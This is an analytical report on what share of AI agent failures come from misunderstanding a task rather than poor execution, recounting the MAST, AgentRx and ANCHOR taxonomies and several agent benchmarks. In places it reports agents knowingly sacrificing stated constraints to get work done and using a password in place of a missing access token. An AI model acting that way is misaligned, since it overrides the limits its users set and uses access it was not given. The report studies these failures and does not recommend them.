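# How often AI agents fail by misunderstanding the task rather than by carrying it out badly

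## What it means for an agent to misunderstand a task

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task by taking actions with tools, such as running code, searching files or filling in a web form. It chooses each action based on the result of the previous one. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, use the term for AI systems that accomplish tasks "by autonomously interacting with the world", and mention agents that write research reports, make purchases and develop software.

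A task's *specification* is everything people tell the agent about it. It contains a goal, some idea of what counts as done, and often *constraints*, which are stated limits on how the agent may do the work. A programming task can have several constraints at once. *ANCHOR* (Zhu, Lei and colleagues, 2026), a set of test tasks for checking whether coding agents respect constraints, gives the example of a developer who tells the agent to change files in one folder only, to reproduce the bug before fixing it, and to add a test before reporting that the work is complete.

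A *trace* is the full record of a run: the instructions, the agent's messages, its tool calls and what the tools returned. Some papers call it a "trajectory" or "transcript". Anthropic uses "transcript" in its engineering guidance on testing agents and distinguishes it from the outcome. For example, an agent that books flights may end its transcript by saying it has booked the flight, but the outcome depends on whether a reservation exists in the database.

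An agent can fail because it misunderstood the task, or because it understood the task and carried it out badly. Published findings differ widely on how often each happens. The distinction matters in practice because the two failures call for different fixes. Clearer instructions can fix a misunderstanding, and so can asking the user a question before starting work. Neither helps much when an agent understood the task but wrote a faulty database query, where a more capable model is more likely to help.

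An agent misunderstands a task, in the sense used here, when its plans and actions fit some other task better than the one in the specification. A trace can provide evidence of this. The definition leaves open whether language models understand anything.

### One request, five failures

Suppose the owner of an online shop asks an agent, in February, to "remove inactive customers from the mailing list, but keep anyone who bought this year". The shop's database marks customers as inactive after twelve months without a login. Some of these customers order by telephone, so the second half of the request is there to keep them on the list. The agent reports that it has finished. Several loyal customers then write in to ask why they did not get the next newsletter.

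At least five different histories could lie behind those letters.

In one of them, the agent plans from the start to cut the list down to people who bought this year, and it does so without error. This removes customers who log in every week but last ordered two years ago. The mistake is a *misread goal*, meaning that the agent worked towards something other than what the owner asked for. It broke no constraint, since everyone who bought this year is still on the list, but it treated that exception as the whole task.

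A *broken constraint* looks different in the trace because the agent pursues the right goal but violates a stated limit on how to pursue it. For example, the agent sets out to remove inactive customers, as requested, but removes all of them, including telephone customers who ordered in January.

Now suppose the agent keeps everyone who has ordered since 1 January, but the owner meant the past twelve months. The agent then removes a telephone customer who ordered in November. In February, "this year" could mean either, and nothing in the request settles which. This is a *specification gap*, meaning that the instructions left out or blurred something the task depended on, so no reading was clearly right. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study of 20,574 recorded sessions between developers and coding agents, describes a similar kind of episode, in which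 a developer asks for pagination and the agent builds a page that scrolls endlessly, but the developer wanted separate pages with buttons.

Perhaps a good assistant would have asked about the gap in the request, and an agent that never asks is worse for it, but the gap has to exist before the agent can mishandle it. In their scheme for investigating incidents, Ezell and colleagues classify an unclear request as a feature of the agent's circumstances and misunderstanding a request as an error in the agent's processing. They also allow one incident to have both kinds of cause.

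In an *execution error*, the agent has the right goal and constraints but does the work wrongly. For example, an agent may plan to remove inactive customers and keep recent buyers, but the order system returns orders a hundred at a time, and the agent treats the first hundred as the complete set. It then deletes recent buyers whose orders appear only later. *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026), which tested a coding agent on business software for handling orders and invoices, describes one variety as "correct understanding, incorrect implementation".

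Some execution errors are misunderstandings in the ordinary sense. An agent that takes a database column headed "last contact" to hold the date of the last purchase has misunderstood the database, but not what the owner wants. Tang and colleagues draw the same line between misreading a developer's request and misreading the developer's code. Only a misreading of the request is a misunderstanding of the task.

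Finally, the trace may contain a single command that deletes four hundred addresses, followed by the message "Done". Nothing shows how the agent chose the addresses. It may have dropped the exemption for recent buyers, or it may have searched for them badly. Such a failure is *undetermined*, meaning that the record does not show its cause. Tang and colleagues found 16,118 episodes in which a developer visibly corrected or pushed back against the agent, and they could not determine the cause from the log for 26.85% of them. *AgentRx* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), a system for diagnosing failed runs, likewise allows its automated judge to answer "inconclusive".

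### Mistakes, slips and lapses

Psychologists who study human error drew much the same distinction decades ago. Norman (1981), in *Categorization of Action Slips*, defined a slip as performing an action other than the one intended. He examined roughly a thousand incidents, about 200 of them from his own collection. One person tossed a soiled T-shirt into the toilet instead of the laundry basket, and another put the lid of the sugar bowl on a coffee cup. Both people made a mistake in carrying out a sound intention.

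Norman left errors in choosing goals out of his study and classified them as errors other than slips. He did include forgotten intentions, such as that of a man who stared into the refrigerator, wondering why he was there. James Reason's *Human Error* (1990) called these memory failures *lapses*, separating them from slips, and distinguished both from *mistakes*. *Human Error Types* reproduces Reason's definition of a mistake as a failure of judgement in selecting an objective or in specifying the means to achieve it.

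*The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, a later chapter by Reason, gives medical examples. A physician who writes a prescription for 5 milligrams instead of 0.5 makes a slip. A nurse who delivers a dose late has a lapse. A physician who uses the wrong formula to adjust a dose for a patient with kidney trouble makes a mistake.

The parallel with agents is limited because Reason's "mistake" covers many execution errors as well as all misread goals. The physician who used the wrong formula wanted the right thing for the patient but chose a bad way of achieving it. The agent that stopped at the first hundred orders also made a mistake in Reason's sense, because its plan rested on a false belief about the order system, but it understood the owner's request correctly.

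### Why broken constraints are the awkward case

The agent deleted the telephone customers although the owner had said to keep anyone who bought this year. It may have taken the exemption to cover only people whose first purchase was this year, which would be a misunderstanding and, in Reason's sense, a mistake.

Or perhaps the agent spent an hour merging duplicate addresses, and the conversation became longer than the model can take in at once, so the software around the model removed the oldest messages, including the exemption. That failure would be close to a lapse.

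The trace might also contain a correct restatement of the exemption, then a remark that matching telephone orders would take too long, and then the deletion. In that case, the agent did not misunderstand the task. Reason calls the human equivalent a violation. *Violations and the Varieties of Rule-related Behaviour*, another of his chapters, describes violations as departures from rules that are usually deliberate but not malicious. The standard example is Chernobyl, where the operators deliberately broke procedures by shutting down one safety system after another to finish a test, but did not intend to blow up the reactor.

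Strictly, then, only a misread constraint is a misunderstanding. Zhu and colleagues offer an estimate of how often this happens. They ran seven models on 358 programming tasks, each model under two scaffolds (a scaffold is the program that connects a model to its tools), and had a language model assign a cause to each of 20,726 failed checks on the constraints. It attributed 38.2% of the failures to constraints the agent never perceived, 21.9% to constraints the agent understood but sacrificed to something else, such as getting the code to work, and 5.2% to lack of ability. Partial compliance and interference from the scaffold together accounted for another 21.4%, which leaves about 13% for constraints the agent misunderstood.

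These percentages are less reliable than their decimal places suggest. The labelling model worked from the wording of the constraint and a judge's brief explanation of the failure. It was instructed to pick the most likely cause even when the evidence was unclear, so it could not answer "undetermined". A deeper problem is that the "not perceived" label applies when the agent showed no sign of trying to comply, which would also be true of an agent that noticed a rule and silently ignored it. Zhu and colleagues describe the labels as inferences after the fact.

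Even if we accept the numbers, the share of these failures that counts as misunderstanding depends heavily on the definition. Misread constraints alone make up about 13%. The share rises to just over half if we also count constraints the agent never noticed, on the ground that an agent that misses part of a task has not understood it.

Recorded sessions with real users do not settle whether an agent misunderstood its task or carried it out badly. Tang and colleagues attribute 73.68% of constraint violations to "instruction-following failure", which they describe as a residual label for cases where the agent clearly received the instruction and did not follow it. The label describes what happened but explains little about why. Between February 2025 and April 2026, constraint violations rose as a share of the episodes in their data, while faulty implementations fell.

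Barke and colleagues divide broken constraints between two categories. If the agent misinterprets a constraint and plans accordingly, the failure counts as "intent–plan misalignment", along with misread goals. If the agent ignores a directive, the failure counts as "instruction/plan adherence failure". This division is cleaner in principle, but it requires a trace that shows how the agent interpreted the constraint, and the trace with the four hundred deleted addresses does not. Keeping broken constraints in their own category avoids guessing how the agent read them, but that category then mixes misunderstandings with other failures.

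### The narrow, broad and widest shares

That compromise means that no single number can stand for the share of failures due to misunderstanding. Three are useful. Let G be the number of failures that are misread goals, C the number that are broken constraints and S the number that are specification gaps, and let N be the number of all failures, execution errors and undetermined cases included. Then:

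- narrow share = G / N
- broad share = (G + C) / N
- widest share = (G + C + S) / N

Suppose an annotator sorts 200 failed runs into 20 misread goals, 60 broken constraints, 30 specification gaps, 70 execution errors and 20 undetermined cases. For the same runs, the share of failures due to misunderstanding is 10% under the narrow definition, which counts only misread goals, 40% under the broad definition, which adds broken constraints, and 55% under the widest, which also adds specification gaps.

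Some broken constraints are misread constraints but many are not, so the narrow share understates misunderstanding and the broad share overstates it. If the ANCHOR proportions applied to this invented sample, about 8 of the 60 broken constraints would be misreadings, bringing misunderstandings in the strict sense to 28 failures, or 14%. Adding the constraints the agent never registered would bring the figure to about a quarter. The proportions may well not apply, since ANCHOR counts failed checks in programming tasks, and one run can fail many checks.

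Published categories seldom match any of the three shares exactly. *Wink* (2026), a study of misbehaving coding agents, has a class called "specification drift", in which the agent diverges from the task the user specified. This class is near the broad share because it covers both ignored instructions and changes that do not fit the user's intent. But it also covers agents stuck in infinite loops, which have little to do with instructions or intent.

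The widest share measures something somewhat different, because it counts failures in which the instructions were at fault. Safety research has long counted these separately. *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems* (Reason, 1990) reports an analysis of significant events at nuclear plants in 1983 and 1984. Deficient procedures or documentation made up 43% of the human-performance problems, and failure to follow procedures made up 16%. Reason's chapter on violations attributes a much higher share of such problems in the nuclear industry, nearly 70%, to bad procedures, but there "bad" includes procedures that workers did not know about, could not find or could not understand. The two figures may rest on different reports. Still, the wider definition probably explains part of the gap, because under it an error caused by an incomprehensible procedure counts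 as a fault in the procedure, while another analyst might have counted it as the worker's misreading.

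## Setting the categories, and how they move the share

The nuclear figures depended on what the analysts counted as a bad procedure. Figures for AI agents depend on similar choices, most of which researchers make before anyone labels a trace. Two annotation schemes, MAST and AgentRx, include enough detail for readers to recount their results under other definitions.

### MAST and its largest group

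In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied systems in which several language-model agents divide a task among themselves. ChatDev, for example, imitates a software company, with agents playing the chief executive, the programmer and the reviewer. Six human experts read 150 traces from five such systems and wrote down what went wrong, without starting from a set list of categories. They identified 14 failure modes in three groups, named the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST). A language model then applied the 14 labels to 1,642 runs of seven systems.

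| Group | Failure mode | Share of labels |
|---|---|---|
| System design issues (44.2%) | Step repetition | 15.7% |
| | Unaware of termination conditions | 12.4% |
| | Disobeying the task specification | 11.8% |
| | Loss of conversation history | 2.8% |
| | Disobeying the role specification | 1.5% |
| Inter-agent misalignment (32.3%) | Mismatch between reasoning and action | 13.2% |
| | Task derailment | 7.4% |
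| | Failing to ask for clarification | 6.8% |
| | Conversation reset | 2.2% |
| | Ignoring another agent's input | 1.9% |
| | Withholding information | 0.8% |
| Task verification (23.5%) | Incorrect verification | 9.1% |
| | No or incomplete verification | 8.2% |
| | Premature termination | 6.2% |

The largest group has had several names. The final version of the paper calls it "system design issues" (44.2%). An earlier version called it "specification issues" (41.77%), and a method diagram in the final version still labels it "poor specification" (37.17%). Later papers still use the older names. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey of multi-agent systems, lists the group as "specification and system design failures". *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) quotes the 41.77% under the name "specification issues" and describes MAST as a scheme for design-time failures such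 as ambiguous prompts.

Repeating steps and not knowing when to stop make up 28.1 of the 44.2 percentage points for "specification issues", while disobeying the task specification makes up only 11.8. None of the 14 modes records an ambiguous prompt. The closest is failing to ask for clarification, which belongs to a different group. Anyone who sees only "specification issues, 42%" in a summary will therefore probably overestimate how many failures come from unclear or misunderstood instructions.

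One of the paper's examples shows how misleading the old name can be. Two agents received a maths problem about ribbon and gift bows that left out the quantities. The assistant correctly replied that nobody could solve it without more information, but the other agent kept telling it to continue. The annotators marked the run as "unaware of termination conditions", so it counts towards the big group because of the repeated prompts to continue, not because of the missing quantities.

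Cemri and colleagues class disobedience as a system design failure because, they argue, a well-designed system should work out what a user wants from brief instructions. They asked ChatDev for a standard Wordle game with a daily five-letter word, and it wrote one with a fixed list of words. They then asked explicitly for no fixed word bank and got a fixed list again. In this report's terms, the second run broke a constraint, however the first is classified. The researchers blame the system's design because rewriting the agents' role instructions, with the same model and the same requests, raised ChatDev's success rate from 25.0% to 34.4%. The test set had 32 small programs, so that is three more successes. This is some evidence that design matters, but it does not show that design causes most disobedience, and the researchers also list poor prompts and the limits of the model as possible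 causes.

### Recounting MAST

Three of the 14 modes most closely match the failures counted in the narrow, broad and widest shares. Task derailment, in which agents leave their task for another, resembles a misread goal. Disobeying the task specification resembles a broken constraint, and failing to ask for clarification resembles a specification gap. Adding these modes in that order gives a narrow share of 7.4%, a broad share of 19.2% and a widest share of 26.0%. Counting disobedience to a role as well would add 1.5 points to the broad and widest shares. Even the widest share is far below 44.2%.

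These sums are rough, and the published examples show errors in both directions. One agent, asked how much a man spent at a market, worked out the right answer, $4,500, but then reported how much money he had left. The annotators fairly called this derailment, although the agent had evidently understood the question at first. The example of disobeying the task specification is a chess program that has rules for pawns but only a comment reminding the programmer to add the other pieces, which looks like unfinished work. The example of failing to ask involves a clear request to give five stars to every song in the user's Spotify playlists. The agent lacked an access token and used a password instead.

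The verification group includes a plain misreading. One problem says that a shopper bought 20 fish but never gives their price. The agent took the number of fish for their cost and added $20 to the bill, and the failure was labeled "no or incomplete verification". A check would have caught the error, but the lack of one did not cause it. An annotator using the five categories would have called this a specification gap or a misreading of the problem, and would probably have had to think about which.

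### Shares of labels and shares of runs

Summaries tend to omit that the MAST percentages are shares of all the labels, not of runs. One run can have many labels, yet the percentages add up to 100 across the 14 modes.

A failure's share of labels can be much lower than the share of runs it appears in. In 100 ChatDev runs with Qwen2.5-Coder, an open-weight coding model, the labelling model found disobedience to the task specification in 35 runs, repeated steps in 96 and trouble with stopping in 94. The runs collected 293 labels in all, so disobedience accounts for 12% of the labels but appeared in 35% of the runs. An agent that repeats itself more often will therefore appear to misunderstand its tasks less, as a share of labels, even if it misunderstands them just as often.

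The repetition seems to depend heavily on the software around the model. When the same Qwen model ran inside MetaGPT, another simulated software company, the number of runs with repeated steps fell from 96 in 100 to 35, and the number with trouble stopping fell from 94 to 3.

Some of the labels also appear on successful runs. Cemri and colleagues compared the labels on successful and failed attempts in 30 ChatDev runs and 30 MetaGPT runs. Disobeying the task specification appeared in 33.3% of MetaGPT's successes and 16.7% of its failures. The percentages imply only 12 successes and 18 failures, so the difference may well be noise. Still, a label this common on successful runs cannot by itself be the reason a run failed. MAST describes what goes wrong during runs, but it does not measure how often misunderstanding causes failure.

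The models are also old, ranging from GPT-4 and CodeLlama, which date from 2023, to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025. A seven-billion-parameter version of CodeLlama produced 200 of the 1,642 runs. Those 200 runs received 1,381 labels, about seven per run, and the model repeated steps in 196 of them. The MAST proportions are unlikely to hold for the agents of late 2026.

### AgentRx and one label per failed run

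Barke and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, avoided several of these problems when they built AgentRx. They used only failed runs, 115 in the February 2026 version. For each run, they held a single decisive error responsible for the failure, which they defined as the first error from which the run never recovered. They then assigned each decisive error to one of nine categories.

The runs came from three settings. In τ-bench, one agent handles retail requests, such as exchanges and cancellations, from a customer simulated by a language model. Flash is a team of agents that follows troubleshooting guides when a computer service breaks down. Magentic-One is a general-purpose team that browses the web and works with files. The paper gives a percentage for each category within each setting, and multiplying by the number of runs gives the counts.

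| Category of the decisive error | τ-bench | Flash | Magentic-One | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misinterpretation of tool output | 7 | 14 | 15 | 36 (31.3%) |
| Instruction or plan adherence failure | 3 | 10 | 8 | 21 (18.3%) |
| Under-specified user intent | 8 | 8 | 0 | 16 (13.9%) |
| Intent–plan misalignment | 7 | 0 | 4 | 11 (9.6%) |
| Guardrails triggered | 0 | 0 | 9 | 9 (7.8%) |
| Invention of new information | 0 | 4 | 4 | 8 (7.0%) |
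| System failure | 1 | 6 | 1 | 8 (7.0%) |
| Intent not supported | 2 | 0 | 3 | 5 (4.3%) |
| Invalid invocation | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 (0.9%) |
| Failed runs | 29 | 42 | 44 | 115 |
| Narrow share | 24.1% | 0% | 9.1% | 9.6% |
| Broad share | 34.5% | 23.8% | 27.3% | 27.8% |
| Widest share | 62.1% | 42.9% | 27.3% | 41.7% |

Intent–plan misalignment, in which the agent misinterprets the user's goal or constraints, accounts for 11 of the 115 failed runs. Adding the adherence failures brings the total to 32, and adding the under-specified requests brings it to 48. Misunderstanding therefore accounts for about a tenth, a little over a quarter or about two fifths of failures, depending on which categories count. A later version of the benchmark, with 170 failed runs and a fourth setting, gives 13, 54 and 75, or 7.6%, 31.8% and 44.1%. The new runs changed each share by only a few percentage points, whereas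 going from the narrowest definition to the broadest multiplies the share by more than four.

The pooled figures also hide a large difference between Flash and τ-bench. Flash has no misread goals, perhaps because an agent following a troubleshooting guide has little to interpret. In τ-bench, where customers reveal what they want in conversation, the widest share is 62%. A benchmark with twice as many retail runs would have had a higher pooled share even if the agents behaved the same.

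The shares also depend on which runs are counted. In 22 of the 115 runs, the decisive problem was a missing tool, a blocked website or safety filter, or a system that did not respond, so the agent may have understood its task and done nothing wrong. There is a good case for leaving these runs out when asking how often agents fail by misunderstanding rather than by poor execution. Among the remaining 93, with the same labels, the shares are 11.8%, 34.4% and 51.6%, which moves the widest share from a minority to a majority.

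### What the AgentRx labels contain

The broad share is uncertain because the adherence category covers breaches of the operator's policy, a coordinating agent's orders and the agents' own plan, as well as breaches of the user's instructions. It also includes tool calls that were not in the plan. In one annotated Magentic-One run, the browsing agent repeatedly failed to find information for the date in question, and the annotators recorded an adherence failure each time. The agent was apparently trying to do what the coordinating agent had asked, so this report would class these as execution errors. These labels mark intermediate errors, and the table counts only one decisive error per run, but they show how the annotators used the category. An unknown number of the 21 runs with this label involve a limit that the user stated, so the true broad share could be anywhere from 9.6% to 27.8%.

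The narrow share may be too high for a similar reason. In the same Magentic-One run, the coordinating agent kept trying to get its information by email. The annotators marked eight such steps as intent–plan misalignment, explaining that email was not a good strategy, but choosing a bad strategy for the right goal is an execution error.

Misinterpretation of tool output, the most common category at 31.3% of the decisive errors, is also an execution error, despite its name. In the typical case, an agent looks up a shop's T-shirts and then gives the customer the wrong number of options. The agent knew what the customer wanted but misread the catalogue. Counting this category as misunderstanding the task would raise the total from 11 runs to 47, or 41% of failures.

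### Putting the schemes side by side

Schemes also change as researchers borrow them. *AgentAtlas* (Mazaheri and Mazaheri, 2026) states that it adopts AgentRx's nine categories with minor changes of terminology, but its list is different. It adds wrong tool selection, recovery failure and looping, and omits under-specified requests, blocked access and system failures.

The list includes "goal misinterpretation" and defines it to cover misread constraints. But the 400 synthetic traces in their test set use eight failure labels, none of which is a misread goal, and a separate field for the source of the error has no such option either. A study that applied the test set's labels to real runs would report a narrow share of zero whatever the agents did.

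The table below matches the three schemes to the five categories as closely as possible, with a sixth row for what does not fit.

| Category | MAST | AgentRx | AgentAtlas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misread goal | Task derailment | Intent–plan misalignment (includes misread constraints) | Goal misinterpretation (includes misread constraints; absent from the test set) |
| Broken constraint | Disobeying the task specification; arguably disobeying the role specification | Instruction or plan adherence failure (includes breaches of the agents' own plan) | Constraint violation |
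| Specification gap | Failing to ask for clarification, in part | Under-specified user intent | None |
| Execution error | The other ten modes | Misinterpretation of tool output; invention of new information; invalid invocation | Wrong tool; wrong argument or target; observation failure; recovery failure; looping; contaminated state or memory |
| Undetermined | None | "Inconclusive", available to the automated judge | None |
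| Outside the five | None | Intent not supported; guardrails triggered; system failure | Unsafe trust of external content |

No row is an exact translation. Barke and colleagues ran their automated judge on 1,022 MAST runs and found that 7.6% of them received a category with no counterpart in MAST. Plan adherence was the most frequent category overall. In MAST's own count, the most frequent mode is step repetition, and a repeated step can easily count as an "unnecessary action", which AgentRx defines as an adherence failure. I may therefore have put the same behaviour under execution error in one column and broken constraint in the next, which is a good reason not to compare the broad shares of the two schemes directly.

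### What to settle before labelling starts

Anyone measuring the share again should first decide what unit to count. The AgentRx approach, which labels only failed runs and assigns one decisive error to each, is better for finding out why runs fail. Annotators can also list the other errors, since developers will want them, but the two kinds of count should never appear in the same table.

Faults in the instructions and faults in following them need separate categories, a distinction that the name "specification issues" blurred. Even AgentRx's label for under-specified requests covers both a missing fact and the agent's failure to ask for it. In τ-bench the simulated customer can answer questions, so the eight runs with that label may be due as much to agents not asking as to customers leaving facts out. It would help to record whether the agent had someone to ask about each specification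 gap.

When an agent breaks a constraint, annotators should record whether the user, the operator, another agent or the agent itself set it. Readers could then work out how many of the 21 adherence failures in AgentRx belong in the broad share without rereading the traces.

Environment failures also need a category, and a decision in advance about whether they count in the denominator. Undetermined cases need the same, and the ANCHOR labels had no category for them.

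Borderline cases will still turn up, and rules for them are easier to write early. AgentRx's checklist handles them by ruling out other explanations. For instance, a failure counts as an invalid tool call only if the trouble was not mainly a network fault or a blocked page, and as intent–plan misalignment only if the agent misunderstood the request and was not merely missing information. The five histories of the shop's mailing list are a convenient test of such rules, because two annotators who cannot agree on them will not agree on real cases. Under AgentRx, the agent that stopped at the first hundred orders goes under misinterpretation of tool output, which expressly includes reading only part of an output. The agent that deleted the telephone customers could go under misalignment or adherence, depending on what it took the exemption to mean.

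The list of categories itself influences the labels, because a labeller choosing from a list will rarely report something that is not on it. Mazaheri and Mazaheri had eight language models diagnose their 400 synthetic traces twice, once choosing from the list and once in their own words. A simple matching rule and a further model then converted the free-form diagnoses into the listed categories. Without the list, agreement with the intended label dropped by 15 to 40 percentage points, depending on the model. Some of the drop may come from the conversion, which nobody validated, and one model had written all the traces.

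Barke and colleagues had their annotators write a short description of each error, tied to a step in the trace, and only then grouped the descriptions into categories. This order is worth copying even when the categories already exist, because if the descriptions are published with the labels, readers who define the categories differently can reclassify the failures.

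## What benchmark runs show

The share of benchmark failures that come from misunderstanding the task depends partly on how the tasks were written. Agents have much more room to misread requests collected in people's own words than tasks that state every requirement.

ElderBench and OfficePrism are near opposite ends of this range. Both consist of requests in Chinese, but the average request is about 16 characters long in ElderBench and 127 in OfficePrism.

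### Requests in people's own words

For *ElderBench*, Zhan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 28 people aged 59 to 84 about what they did on their smartphones and what they would like help with, without offering a list of tasks or sample phrasing. They collected 249 usable requests covering 20 Android apps and rated 17.67% of them as clear and explicit. Another 38.15% had a clear goal but lacked details that an agent would need, and 19.28% described a problem without asking for anything ("The sound is too low, I cannot hear it"). Others referred to whatever was on the screen ("Screenshot this page").

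The team tested nine models and agents on these requests. One was AutoGLM, a phone agent that runs on a nine-billion-parameter model. The team also examined by hand all 63 of its failures on the 130 tasks that ran in live apps. They attributed 36 failures (57.1%) to "intent/capability boundary" and 21 (33.3%) to planning and keeping track of progress. Four came from wrong beliefs about the phone, such as assuming that it had a certain app, and two from faulty taps or malformed actions.

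The class behind the 57.1% figure mixes misunderstandings with other failures, judging by the examples Zhan and colleagues give. In one, the agent misread the goal by treating the complaint about the sound as a question instead of a request to change the volume. In another, the agent could not work out what "turn this off" referred to. If the screen showed only one thing that was on, the agent ignored information it had and misread the request, but if the screen showed several, the request was incomplete. The class also includes agents that kept looking for a function that the app lacked or the phone's permissions blocked. Such an agent may have understood the request but failed to notice that it could not carry it out.

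The researchers do not break the 36 failures down further. If the three kinds were equally common, which is only a guess, 12 of the 63 failures (19%) would be misread goals. The true number could be much lower, or close to 36.

The test setup probably also inflates this class of failures. Each agent receives a single message and can only tap, press, swipe, type, go back or go to the home screen, so it can't ask what "this" means. Zhan and colleagues chose this design partly because most phone agents currently work from one message, which makes it a fair test of those agents. An assistant that could ask questions would avoid some of these failures, but only when it noticed that something was unclear.

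In ElderBench, AutoGLM's success was only weakly correlated with how requests were worded. The correlation was −0.15 for incomplete sentences and −0.12 for indirect requests. It was +0.26 for requests to look something up, so the kind of task seems to have mattered at least as much as the phrasing. In a sample of 100 requests, AutoGLM completed 16 of the 38 under-specified ones but only 5 of the 18 clear ones. The clear requests may have involved harder tasks, and 18 is a small number. Rewording the same request is a better test than comparing different requests because it keeps the task fixed, and AutoGLM did complete more tasks when Zhan and colleagues tried it.

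### Requests written to be complete

For *OfficePrism*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2027) built 420 office tasks set in an invented company with 75 employees. Each task stays within one business function, such as finance or legal affairs. In one task, the agent must identify the head of the design department, find that person's main email account and switch on an out-of-office message, using the text supplied in the ticket.

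A language model wrote each ticket, its expected answer and a hidden series of tool calls that carries out the request. Software then ran the hidden calls to check that they worked, and a second call to a model scored the ticket for logic and natural wording. Human curators reviewed the surviving tasks and removed any for which they could not find a reproducible answer. A ticket that two careful readers would interpret differently is unlikely to pass these checks.

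Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a similar method in *LiveGeo* to create map and travel tasks in six cities. They picked a correct answer, derived constraints from it, and had a language model turn the constraints into a request, such as one for a quiet vegetarian café within a ten-minute walk of Oxford Street that takes reservations. They then checked that the request kept every constraint unchanged, and human reviewers looked for remaining ambiguity.

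In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) use a benchmark called HORIZON to test how agents cope as tasks grow longer in web browsing, operating systems, databases and robot control. For the web and operating-system tasks, they kept only those that GPT-5-mini solved every time, then lengthened them by inserting steps or joining several tasks into one, so that any drop in success would come from the added length and not from ambiguity. But this selection also removes every task whose short version GPT-5-mini would have misread, so a low share of misreadings in such a benchmark would be weak evidence that they are rare in ordinary use.

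Even a carefully built benchmark can include tasks that are accidentally ambiguous. The model that wrote the OfficePrism tickets saw at most ten records from each table, but the finished environments hold between 4,701 and 17,126 records. A description that fits only one record among ten might fit several among thousands. Liu and colleagues report that choosing the wrong one of two similarly named records is a typical mistake. Curators may have caught the unfair cases, but some of these mistakes could come from ambiguous tickets, even though they look like carelessness by the agent.

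### How a dropped condition comes to look like a bad search

The best system on OfficePrism's leaderboard, Kimi K3 running in the DeepAgents scaffold, failed 101 of the 420 tasks. Liu and colleagues labelled each failure by comparing the agent's answer with the expected answer, and its tool calls with the hidden reference calls. A task could fail both comparisons.

Of the causes of answer errors, 25% were wrong values or entities, 24% were extra items, 24% were missing items and only 4% were formatting problems. Of the causes of database errors, 60% were writes to the wrong record or with the wrong value, 28% were required writes that the agent never made, and 11% were redundant or duplicate writes. Liu and colleagues conclude that the remaining room for improvement lies in selecting records precisely and writing to the database carefully, "rather than in language ability".

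I think this conclusion goes further than the labels support. Liu and colleagues call these labels root causes, but "extra items" describes a symptom, an error in the answer. All five histories of the shop's mailing list end with people missing from it, so a comparison with the correct list would give each of them the same label. Liu and colleagues mention searches with "a slightly wrong filter" as another typical mistake. An agent would return too many records whether it dropped a condition from the request or remembered the condition but entered it badly.

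In one of their own cases, a single wrong answer contained two errors that probably had different causes. The ticket referred to a fraud report involving three people, without naming them, and asked for an alert listing any of them whose contract expired before 31 December 2025. The agent was again Kimi K3, in a different scaffold. It found all the dates but treated 29 October 2025 as later than 31 December 2025 and left that employee off the list. This was an execution error, because the agent applied the right test and got the comparison wrong. It also listed an employee with no active contract, following a rule it had made up. That looks more like a misreading of the condition, or perhaps a gap in the condition itself.

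Given how the tickets came about, most of the 101 failures in OfficePrism may well be execution errors. But the labelling scheme has no class for misreading, so the chart would look the same even if misreading were common.

LiveGeo classifies the same kind of event by the agent's mistake rather than by the flaw in the result. Its "intent-to-search failure" class covers agents that turn the user's requirements into unsuitable search, filtering or verification conditions. An agent that searched for cafés near Oxford Street without the vegetarian condition would fall in this class, while in OfficePrism the resulting list would count as having extra items. Zhou and colleagues attribute 20.4% of failures to this class when nothing in the world changes during the run. The largest class, at 37.3%, is "evidence hallucination", in which the agent bases its decision on factual claims that the evidence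 does not support. Most of those are presumably execution errors.

The 20.4% figure covers nine fairly recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. On average, they succeeded on only about a fifth of the 1,088 unchanging tasks, so there were many failures to study. This figure is an upper limit on misread goals in this class, because an agent can understand "quiet" and still choose a useless search term for it. The figure varies between models and reaches 29.8% for Claude Sonnet 5.

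The labelling method adds some uncertainty. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed causes for each failure, Claude Opus 5 chose the main one, and human reviewers screened the results. Both models therefore judged their own failures as well as their competitors'. Claude Opus 5 also had to choose a main cause even when the evidence supported none of the proposed causes, though it marked such choices as low-confidence.

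### Assumptions about the task and about the machine

The largest set of hand-checked labels comes from coding agents. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) collected runs on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks in which a program tests the final state of the machine. They ran seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, in each of three scaffolds. After filtering, 1,794 runs remained, of which 1,184 failed. Shares of failures should be calculated from the 1,184, though summaries are likely to quote the larger number. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels, and two people then reviewed every failed run in full and decided the final label.

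Each failed run received one cause for its decisive error. Zhao and colleagues class 57.9% of these causes as "epistemic", meaning that the agent had the information it needed, or could easily have got it, and misused it. The similarity to ElderBench's 57.1% is a coincidence. Much of the epistemic group is unrelated to the request, including misreading a command's output (4.4%), pressing on despite contrary evidence (4.1%) and acting before basic checks (3.7%).

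Two of the causes are more relevant to misunderstanding. "Specification neglect" (14.9%, about 176 runs) means the agent ignored or forgot an explicitly stated requirement. This is close to a broken constraint, though some of the requirements may have been part of the goal itself. "False premise", the most common cause at 30.7%, means the agent acted on an unverified assumption about the task or the environment. An assumption about the task could well be a misread goal, while one about the environment is an execution error.

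The published percentages don't separate false premises about the task from false premises about the environment, but the worked example is about the environment. An agent tried to create a folder with `sudo`, a command that runs other commands with administrator rights, and the system reported that `sudo` was not found. The agent concluded that it lacked permission, created the folder somewhere else and applied the requested access rules there. It knew what the user wanted but was wrong about the system. If most false premises are of this kind, misread goals are a small share of these failures. If all of them concerned the task, the narrow share would be 30.7%. The broad share therefore lies between 14.9% and 45.6%.

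A side experiment suggests why failures from ignored requirements are easy to undercount. Zhao and colleagues gave another model the opening steps of runs and asked whether each run had already passed the point of no return. The model caught 3% of the failures due to ignored requirements when it knew only the task's name, and 22% when it also had the task's core requirements. An agent that forgets a requirement can look as if it is working normally to someone who doesn't know the requirements, so anyone who labels traces without the original request will miss many such failures.

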